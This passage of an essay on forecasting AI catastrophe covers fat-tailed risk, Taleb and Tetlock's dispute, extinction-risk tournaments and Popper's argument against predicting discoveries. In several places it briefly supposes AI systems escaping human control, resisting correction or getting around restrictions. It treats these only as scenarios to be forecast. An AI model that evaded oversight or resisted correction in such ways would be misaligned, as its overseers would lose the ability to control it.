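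The advice on exposure does distinguish between the two surprises. A company that has borrowed heavily on the assumption that AI progress will continue is exposed to a stall in that progress, and a country that has connected its power grid to an AI system it can't switch off is exposed to a loss of control. Both can reduce their exposure without agreeing on a forecast.

### A disaster with a maximum

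The infinite values in the table can't be true of deaths, because no disaster can kill more people than there are. Taleb usually treats a variable as unbounded when its maximum is this large, but *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) takes the maximum into account.

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million, a sign of fat tails. A curve fitted directly to these tolls suggests an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb call the average "apparently" infinite because a toll can't exceed the world population, but the recorded tolls are too far below that limit for its effect to show in the data. The largest are around 150 million, and the world population was 7.7 billion when they wrote.

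Their solution is to stretch the scale. They replace each toll Y with

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where H is the ceiling and L is now the smallest toll that counts. Far below the ceiling, this changes almost nothing. If L is negligible, a toll of 150 million becomes about 151 million. Near the ceiling it changes a great deal, so that 7.6 billion becomes about 33 billion, and the ceiling itself moves to infinity. They fit the tail on the stretched scale, where there really is no limit, and convert the result back into deaths.

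This gives a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean" because it isn't visible in the data. For pandemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. They had developed the method for wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). Taleb reports in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that the true average for wars is probably at least three times the recorded one.

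The estimate of α for pandemics is rough. Cirillo and Taleb fit the tail to roughly 25 pandemics, and their result corresponds to an α of about 0.62. One standard error either way gives a range from about 0.47 to 0.91, and two standard errors raise the upper end to about 1.7. To test for errors in the historical sources, they varied each death toll at random by up to 20%, 10,000 times, and α stayed below 1. That test can't make up for having so few large pandemics, although a later check on random subsets of the 72 pandemics also gave values below 1.

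### Does the theory apply to extinction?

Human extinction either happens or doesn't, and if it happens the number of deaths is fixed, unlike in a pandemic of unknown size. In the formula for expected harm, K is then the whole population. Deaths can't exceed K, so the integral is zero and the expected number of deaths is the probability of extinction times the population. Taleb allows for this exception in his own paper on binary forecasts, where he notes that the two quantities are equal when the impact doesn't grow beyond the threshold.

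If the ceiling H is a population of 8 billion, the tail index stays at 0.5 all the way up to H, and any disaster that would have exceeded H kills everyone, then the ratio of expected harm to K × P_K is 2√(H/K) − 1. The ratio falls to 1 as K approaches H, which closes the gap.

| Forecast is about a disaster that kills at least | Expected harm divided by K × P_K |
|---|---|
| 8 million people | about 62 |
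| 800 million people | about 5.3 |
| 4 billion people | about 1.8 |
| everyone | 1 |

Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts therefore applies strongly to "an AI disaster that kills millions" but not to "AI kills everyone". Many forecasts of AI catastrophe fall between these two. If a forecaster defines catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, the stated probability can leave out most of the expected harm. Philosophers who also count the people who would never be born would say the size of the loss is uncertain even for extinction. That uncertainty comes from ethics and guesses about the far future, and a tail index does not measure it.

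Errors behave better too. Halving the probability of extinction halves the expected deaths, whatever α is.

The probability of extinction is still hard to estimate. Extinction belongs to the second quadrant, where the decision is simple but the event is far out in the tail. Taleb argues that the rarer an event is, the more theory one needs to estimate its probability, because there are fewer cases to count. For human extinction there are none. Cirillo and Taleb's curve doesn't provide the probability either. They move the ceiling to infinity, so no pandemic ever reaches it, which is sensible for estimating an average but gives extinction a probability of zero. A curve fitted to plagues also wouldn't describe AI. A forecast of extinction from AI has to rest on an argument about how AI systems would behave, and one can't check that argument with the mathematics of fat tails.

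The case for reducing exposure does apply to AI catastrophe, and it is stronger there than for market losses, which can be recovered from. A bank that fails, for example, can reopen under new owners. Taleb and his co-authors compare irreversible risks to Russian roulette, where averaging the results over many rounds makes no sense because the player doesn't survive to play them. They ask for "evidence of no harm" before anyone accepts such a risk, which is a form of the precautionary principle.

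### Is "black swan" a useful category?

Industrial safety researchers have argued about what "black swan" should cover. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. This includes events nobody knew were possible, events that other people knew about, and events that people had considered but dismissed as too improbable to matter. An Offshore Norge report for the oil and gas industry, to which Aven contributed, has a similarly wide definition that includes events people "had ignored".

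Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, want to keep the term "black swan" for events that nobody knew were possible. They think the wider definition leads to bad risk management. Their concern is understandable, since a company that ignored its own engineers could excuse itself by calling an accident a black swan. Aven could answer that the wider definition instead gives companies a reason to look for what others already know. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans*, found that the relationship between black swans, grey swans and dragon-kings (the physicist Didier Sornette's term for extremes with a special cause of their own) was still unclear.

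Whether an AI catastrophe counts as a black swan, and for whom, depends on the definition. If an AI system escaped human control in the way Yudkowsky has described, the escape would be a black swan on Aven's definition for a minister who had read the warning and dismissed it. It wouldn't be a black swan for anyone on Haugen and Vinnem's definition, because people had described it beforehand.

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell writes in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012) that industry and government have used these metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything about the risk. Most disasters have warning signs, and Stanford University's summary of her work, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), reports that she considers true black swans extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of the few examples.

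Her best case is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which a tsunami wrecked in March 2011. She says its designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced similar waves. Two such waves in about 1,140 years is roughly one every 570 years, so by this crude count a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 7% chance of being hit by one. The designers could have found this danger in the history of the coast, but not in the plant's own operating record.

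Paté-Cornell instead proposes working out how a system's parts could fail, including how one failure makes another more likely, and watching for early signals. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she adds that an organisation has to know how often each signal gives a false alarm and how often it misses a real danger. Her method gives probabilities for scenarios so that people can decide what to reinforce, but she doesn't claim that it predicts accidents.

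Taleb would agree with Paté-Cornell about not waiting, and he blames people who mistake a calm record for safety. They disagree about the probabilities. He calls scenario analysis a method for suckers, because it relies on past disasters or on theories that merely seem to make sense. I think Fukushima supports Paté-Cornell, since engineers could have used ordinary methods to predict both the wave and how it would disable the plant. Her method works less well where nobody understands how the parts interact. Engineers know how a pump fails, but they can't yet list the ways a highly capable AI system might fail. Taleb would be partly right to scorn a precise probability built from such a list, though the early signals would still be worth watching.

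Statisticians disagree with Taleb less than his tone would suggest. In *The limits of statistics*, a response to the 2008 essay, Briggs says that he and Taleb have nearly the same central thesis, which is that people are too sure of themselves. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo quote, agreed during the Covid-19 pandemic that point forecasts are close to useless, and added that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard. Taleb says his disputes are with people who use statistical methods without understanding them, and never with the statisticians who build them.

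Taleb's own statements about the tail index are in tension, though. In 2008 he stressed how badly people estimate it and how much damage the errors do. In 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that tail indices become apparent fairly quickly and that the methods for measuring them are "quite potent". Both can be true if estimates of the index are good enough to show that a domain is dangerous but too uncertain to predict how large the next loss will be. That position is defensible, but it makes exact figures such as a shadow mean of 20.1 million harder to justify.

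### What Taleb has said about AI

In a Bloomberg interview on 23 February 2026, Taleb warned about investing in AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End*, he said that the rise in AI shares depended on too few companies, that investors were overestimating how long the leaders would stay ahead, and that some software companies were likely to go bankrupt. He also worried that large technology firms were spending heavily on AI infrastructure that might not make a profit for years. He expected any fall to be large and advised investors to keep hedges, positions that pay out in a crash.

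This is how he usually applies his theory. He gave no date for the fall and accepted that the rise might continue for a while. He described a structure that would break badly and told people to limit their losses. He also has an interest in the advice, because he is a scientific adviser to Universa Investments, which specialises in such hedges.

Taleb's warning is about share prices, so it doesn't support forecasts of an AI catastrophe. AI companies could lose most of their market value without any AI system harming anyone. A crash would probably slow AI development by cutting off money for chips and data centres, an outcome closer to the forecast that progress will stall. The shares could also collapse because AI works too well, if cheap AI tools destroy the software companies whose bankruptcy Taleb expects. Either cause could produce the same fall in prices, so a properly hedged investor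 could profit without knowing which one was responsible.

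## Can forecasting skill be checked on events too rare to score?

An investor who hedges as Taleb advises doesn't need to forecast the crash, but a government dividing its budget between AI safety, pandemics and nuclear weapons has to estimate how likely each danger is. It would like those estimates to come from people with a good forecasting record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades measuring such records and has shown that some people forecast better than others. He and Taleb have argued in print about whether that skill is any use for predicting events that almost never happen.

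### How tournaments keep score

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the best-known series. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report that their team answered more than 400 questions over four years. It scored 25% to 70% better than the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The most accurate participants became known as *superforecasters*.

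The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give it for a yes-or-no question as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Always saying 50% scores 0.5.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.42. If they claim to be certain it will happen, they can expect a worse score, 0.6, because the rule heavily penalizes the 30% of cases in which they are wrong.

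A forecaster's score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. IARPA therefore wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones. It avoided questions nobody can answer, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, and questions everybody can answer, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow. Its experts picked questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013.

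This was a sensible way to find skilled forecasters, but it left out the events that matter most in an argument about extinction. The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. Karger and his co-authors prefer a logarithmic score for such events, which is the natural logarithm of f, the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, and there is no lower limit.

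| Stated probability of the event | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.960 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.996 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | minus infinity |

If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected Brier score less than 1% worse than that of someone who says 1%, and an expected log score about 25% worse. A forecaster who calls an event impossible can never recover under the log score if it happens, though they can under the Brier score.

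Better scoring helps only if some of the events happen. If none do, both rules give the best score to whoever said zero.

### Taleb's charge and Tetlock's reply

In their paper on point forecasts, Taleb and colleagues call superforecasting a "masquerade". They accept that people can forecast yes-or-no questions and that the Brier score suits them. But they object that, with fat tails, a risk manager can't tell from a probability how large a loss could be. They say that using "sports-like" tournaments rather than the statistics of extremes to assess extreme risks "violates elementary probability theory".

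Taleb and his co-authors also point out that people act on forecasts. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease adviser, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read this as a signal of what could happen if nobody acted, and think we shouldn't grade it for accuracy. If people had responded and kept infections low, a tournament would have scored a useful warning as a bad forecast.

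Juliette Kayyem, a disaster-management expert quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, would judge such work by the harm avoided, for example whether 4,000 people die or 100,000. That is a better standard for officials than whether the disaster happened. But nobody can count the deaths that didn't happen, so someone whose warning was baseless can also claim it saved lives.

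Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that they had never set out to measure extreme risks. They wanted to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers. They compared Taleb to someone who dismisses an invention that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. They also noted that Taleb, in *The Black Swan*, had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which showed that political experts were badly calibrated. They asked why Brier scores could show that experts forecast badly but not that other people forecast well.

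The reply then turns to signal detection theory, which measures how well a forecaster tells real dangers from false ones separately from how readily they raise the alarm. The *hit rate* is the share of real events for which a forecaster raises the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-events for which they do. Anyone can raise their hit rate by giving more warnings, but they will also give more false ones. A more skilled forecaster achieves the same hit rate with a lower false-alarm rate.

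| Hit rate | False-alarm rate for superforecasters | False-alarm rate for regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

These figures come from hypothetical curves that Tetlock and his co-authors based on rough estimates of skill in the IARPA tournaments. In this illustration, even superforecasters have to raise false alarms for half of all non-events to catch 84% of real events.

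On this view the two research programmes complement each other. Tetlock tries to reduce the number of false alarms for each event correctly predicted, while Taleb persuades people to accept more false alarms when the possible loss is enormous. Forecasters are responsible for accuracy, but policymakers should decide how many false alarms to tolerate, because that is a value judgement.

Both sides had made concessions by this point. Taleb and his co-authors had written that there are "frivolous risk claims", just as there are frivolous lawsuits, and had limited their call for precaution to systemic risks. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They write that nobody has tested whether their selection and training produce teams that can handle extreme risks, and that it might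 take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated on them.

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues deny that the programmes are complementary. They argue that the probability of passing a threshold can fall while the expected loss rises, if the events beyond it become rarer but larger. They reject the term "false positive" for risk and insurance, and add that warning isn't the same as predicting. They also ask for evidence that anybody would act differently if a better forecast raised the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

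Protection that would completely prevent a loss is worth buying when the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. Moving from 15% to 17% therefore changes the decision only if protection costs between 15% and 17% of the loss, which will rarely be the case. Tetlock's own example is stronger. He asks what an American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That increase would change the decision about any protection costing between 1% and 10% of the loss, which covers far more of a president's options.

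The exchange became less useful when it turned to money. Tetlock's side challenged Taleb to publish the results of his hedging strategies. Taleb's side answered that a single track record proves nothing and that investment records can hide the risk of a rare large loss, then asked why superforecasters aren't rich. By Taleb's own argument, a fortune would prove little about skill, because it is also a single track record.

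Taleb is right that a good record of forecasting events with probabilities between 10% and 90% doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate for a one-in-a-thousand disaster is reliable, and Tetlock largely agrees. But Taleb's arguments don't show that better estimates of moderately likely events are useless. Some of those events, such as a small naval clash, may be early signs of the disaster he worries about.

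### How much evidence would it take?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many different disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and a critic thinks the chance is much lower. If the forecaster is right and the events are independent, the chance that none of n disasters happens is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So we need about 300 questions, with no disaster in any of them, to reject the 1% rate at the 5% level, the usual standard in statistics. To reject a rate of 0.1%, we need about 3,000.

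IARPA's tournaments produced roughly 100 questions a year, so collecting 3,000 would take about 30 years. If a danger gives us only one trial a year, as with nuclear war between two particular countries, collecting 3,000 trials would take 3,000 years. Questions about AI are also rarely independent. Ten questions about whether different AI systems will escape control this year may all depend on the same few safety techniques, so ten answers of "no" are weaker evidence than ten separate trials would be.

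When disasters are rare, even forecasters who catch most of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose superforecasters raise the alarm in 84% of situations that end in disaster and 50% of those that don't, and that one situation in 1,000 ends in disaster. Out of 100,000 situations, they would raise the alarm for 84 of the 100 that end in disaster and for 49,950 of the 99,900 that don't. About 0.17% of their alarms, or 84 out of 50,034, would be right.

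| How often situations end in disaster | Alarms that are right with 84% hits and 50% false alarms | Alarms that are right with 50% hits and 16% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | about 30% | about 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.17% | about 0.31% |

At the same level of skill, alarms that are quite informative in an IARPA tournament would almost always be wrong about a one-in-a-thousand danger. For half their alarms to be right while still catching 84% of disasters, forecasters would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 50% to less than 0.1%. Even this calculation favors the forecasters, because it assumes they are as skilled with rare events as with common ones, which nobody has shown.

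An alarm that is right 0.17% of the time raises the estimated danger from 0.1% to 0.17%, which may be enough to justify acting on it if the response takes little effort and the disaster would be terrible. But a forecaster who issues such alarms will be publicly wrong hundreds of times for each time they are right. Neither the people who stop listening after the tenth false alarm nor the forecaster who keeps warning them is being foolish.

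### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and several colleagues tried to use forecasting tournaments for questions about extinction anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They answered 172 questions covering periods from the near future to the end of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, and the organisers encouraged them both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts.

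| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover all causes together. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

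The tournament's organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would combine into a consensus, but Astral Codex Ten writes in *The Extinction Tournament* that this didn't happen. Hardly anyone had changed their mind after four months of discussion, even with money on offer for persuading people.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as an ideal reasoner would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved embarrassingly wrong for decades. Participants with strong concerns about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

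There are more mundane explanations too. Former participants who commented on the announcement described anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a random sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The median of 6% therefore reflects what these experts thought, and a different group might have given a very different figure.

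Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

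### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could compare the two groups' accuracy for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On questions about three AI benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%.

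Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the people with the best short-term scores didn't share any particular view of the long-term risks, so the results don't show that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

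The two sides also may not differ on the short-term questions. The most and least worried participants largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators while disagreeing about AI extinction. If two theories make the same predictions for 2024, we can't use the events of 2024 to judge which is right about 2100.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The turkey, which expected no change, would have scored well in such a tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

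Experts have continued to underestimate AI since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Forecasters have adjusted somewhat. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026, found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

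Superforecasters may even have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them already. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable, since the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and estimated the rest of the comparison by extrapolation.

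Cheap and accurate AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions a day, but it would still be hard to check anyone's skill at forecasting rare disasters, because there would be too few disasters to score the forecasts against.

These errors are good evidence that people who expect slow AI progress should expect somewhat faster progress, but they are less direct evidence about extinction. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might think dangerous AI is a long way off, in which case the estimate should now rise. But the superforecaster might instead think that even a very capable AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and a high score on a programming test is little evidence about that.

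### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They consider three ways to support such a number. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, but there are no similar events. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which we can't check because there is no record of extinctions to compare it with.

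Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar case using the London merchant John Graunt, who in 1662 worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before age six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. A person who gives AI a 30% chance of killing everyone can't be corrected this way, because if humanity survives, they can say they gave survival a 70% chance.

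The essay adds that estimating the chance of a unique event requires first deciding what kind of event it is. AI extinction could be seen as a new technology going wrong, a species dying out, or a new form of intelligence replacing an old one. Each description suggests a different probability, and people's estimates do range from Yudkowsky's 95% or more to the investor Marc Andreessen's zero.

Part of this criticism, that a single outcome fits any probability between 0 and 1, would also count against forecasts we trust. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor sunshine shows that the number was wrong. We trust weather forecasters because of their record over many days, and extinction forecasts differ in having no such record. The Cosmos essay accepts this about forecasts in general. It argues that a record on elections is no evidence about extinction, whereas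 the superforecasters' defenders think it is at least some evidence of how carefully a person reasons.

People can break a forecast of AI catastrophe into parts and test some of them. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that somebody builds AI able to overpower humanity this century, a 30% chance that such an AI escapes control, and a 40% chance that the escape kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 9.6%. We can check the first number against the pace of AI progress, and the second against experiments on how AI systems behave when people try to correct them. If the evidence goes against the forecaster and they never change the 9.6%, that suggests they didn't derive it from these parts.

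The problem is the last number, the chance that an escape kills everyone. Suppose both sides came to agree on the 80% and the 30%, but one put this last chance at 1% and the other at 90%. Their totals would be 0.24% and 21.6%, which differ by a factor of 90. Most of the disagreement would remain even after they had settled the testable parts.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 6%, or any other single figure, as a measurement, but that governments still need some view of the probability. A minister who rejects a safety measure because it costs too much has judged that the danger is too small to justify the price, even if nobody wrote down a number.

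### Nobody would be left to score it

Extinction creates a further scoring problem that other rare events don't. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody is alive to credit the forecaster, so people can only score such forecasts when extinction hasn't happened.

The Brier score works for events such as elections because forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. This fails for extinction, because a forecast will be scored only if humanity survives. Suppose someone believes that the chance of extinction is 20%. If humanity survives, their score will be 2p², where p is the probability they stated. Lower scores are better, so they do best by stating zero, which expresses a confidence they don't have. The log score has the same defect.

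In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed a partial solution called reciprocal scoring. The organisers put excellent forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The results arrive within days, and if the method works as intended, each team's best strategy is to think hard about the question and assume that the other team will too. In the persuasion tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which counts slightly in favour of those estimates. But the method can't detect an error that both teams share, and Karger and colleagues call it a silver standard, to use when the gold standard of real outcomes isn't available.

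Humanity's long survival is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. If humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be left to check. Philosophers call this an *observer selection effect*.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited worlds. Half have no risk of extinction, and the other half have a 1% risk each year. After a century, all 500 safe worlds and about 183 of the dangerous ones still have people. Historians on all 683 worlds find the same record of no extinctions.

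Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. One view is that the record is worthless, since every historian was bound to find it. Another is that it gives them some reason for comfort, since 73% of the surviving worlds are safe, compared with 50% at the start. The second view seems right for someone who was alive at the beginning of the century and might have died during it. It's more doubtful for people born at the end, who could never have observed anything else.

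The effect is weaker for disasters that leave survivors. Tetlock and his co-authors write that nobody will ever know how lucky we have been to avoid a third world war. Many people would probably survive such a war and could record it, so the lack of one is real evidence, though from only one run of history. This is a reason to study partial failures and near misses in AI, such as cases where a system got around its restrictions and people stopped it. Observers survive those, so the count isn't distorted in the same way.

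### Deciding without a score

Taleb would act without waiting for evidence. His precautionary principle requires evidence of no harm, but only when the possible harm is systemic, meaning that it spreads and multiplies through a whole population and could end in ruin. A contagious disease qualifies even if the risk to each individual is low at first, but road accidents don't, because one crash doesn't cause thousands of others.

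He and his co-authors argue that more uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. A passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off before takeoff, without waiting for better data. Acting early is also cheaper. In a pandemic, they would rather have border checks and masks at the start than a lockdown later.

The arithmetic of rare events supports part of this. Consider a technology that makes a society 50% richer each time it is used but has a 1% chance of destroying it. Each use is an excellent bet on average, because it multiplies expected wealth by 1.485. But after 300 uses the society has only a 5% chance of still existing, and it would take about 300 uses without a disaster to reject a 1% risk. If the risk were real, a society that tried to learn from experience whether the technology was safe would almost certainly be destroyed before it finished.

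Tetlock objects that somebody still has to decide which warnings deserve this treatment. If a frightening story about systemic ruin is enough, anyone with a vivid imagination can veto any technology. His examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the earth.

Limiting the principle to systemic ruin removes many frivolous claims, such as a demand to ban cars because they might end civilisation. It doesn't remove the black hole fear, because swallowing the planet would be systemic ruin. Physicists dismissed that fear because cosmic rays have been hitting stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and the stars are still there. This argument also avoids the observer selection effect, because people would have survived to notice if distant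 stars had been disappearing. The physicists were arguing that the probability is negligible, so Tetlock is right on this point that precaution depends on a probability judgement.

Cost is another reason to estimate the probability of extreme events. According to Karger and his co-authors, an attempted collaboration between Tetlock and Taleb in 2013 collapsed partly over this. Taleb wanted to make institutions robust to extreme events instead of estimating their probability. Tetlock replied that protecting everything is extremely expensive, so people have to estimate probabilities to choose what to protect. Some scholars want scoring rules to penalize forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it. Karger and his co-authors would keep the forecasts honest and let policymakers add the extra caution afterwards. That seems wiser, because a policymaker who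 suspects that forecasters have inflated a number can't tell how much to take off.

A thought experiment that Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging* shows what goes wrong when claims aren't screened. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people in another universe if you refuse. You think there's a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. A trillionth of a quadrillion is 1,000, so by multiplication you should hand over the wallet to save an expected 1,000 lives. If you lower your probability, he can raise the number of people he threatens to kill.

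One response is that if no disaster can kill more people than are alive, a one-in-a-trillion threat to 8 billion people has an expected toll of less than a hundredth of a life. But this limit is much higher for philosophers who count everyone who might live in the future. Another response is that a different stranger might kill the same number of people if you *do* pay, and you have no more reason to believe one threat than the other. This works only while the evidence for both is equally poor, so it also requires judging which is more likely.

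At the probabilities in the tournament, warnings about AI extinction aren't a Pascal's mugging, where a huge loss is used to justify acting on a minuscule chance. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, and people routinely buy insurance against things less likely than 1%. But it's unclear whether we can trust the 1%. If the true figure is 1 in 50, the expected toll is 160 million. If it's 1 in 50 million, the expected toll is 160 people, and other dangers deserve the money more. Estimates from the public shifted by that same factor of a million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

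A government can often make a good decision without settling which forecast is right. Suppose it values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million and is offered a measure that would remove a tenth of all extinction risk this century. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth buying as long as the risk is above 1 in 80,000. The median expert, at 6%, and the median superforecaster, at 1%, would both buy it, and so would someone who thought both estimates were a hundred times too high. If it costs $10 trillion, the risk has to be above 1.25%, so the expert would buy it and the superforecaster would not. The government would then have to decide which forecast to believe.

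## Can a change of paradigm be predicted from inside the paradigm?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can predict discoveries. How dangerous AI is in 2100 will depend on what people discover before then, so his argument seems to show that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction. An expert who puts that risk at 6% and a superforecaster who puts it at 1% both assume that it can be estimated.

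### Popper's argument

Popper summarised the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The book attacks *historicism*, his name for the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to foretell humanity's future. One of his targets was Marxism, which foretold the end of capitalism. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
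2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, least of all in an argument about AI, so the conclusion depends mainly on the second. To predict a discovery in full, someone would have to state it, and they would then already have made it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had clearly understood in 1957 how it would work would have made the discovery then.

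Popper later published a longer proof and credited its technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, and concluded from this that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

Popper ruled out only predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge, and he accepted conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive. Human societies are neither, so Popper thought that the ability to predict eclipses was no reason to expect that anyone could predict revolutions.

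Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. That doesn't prove the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know.

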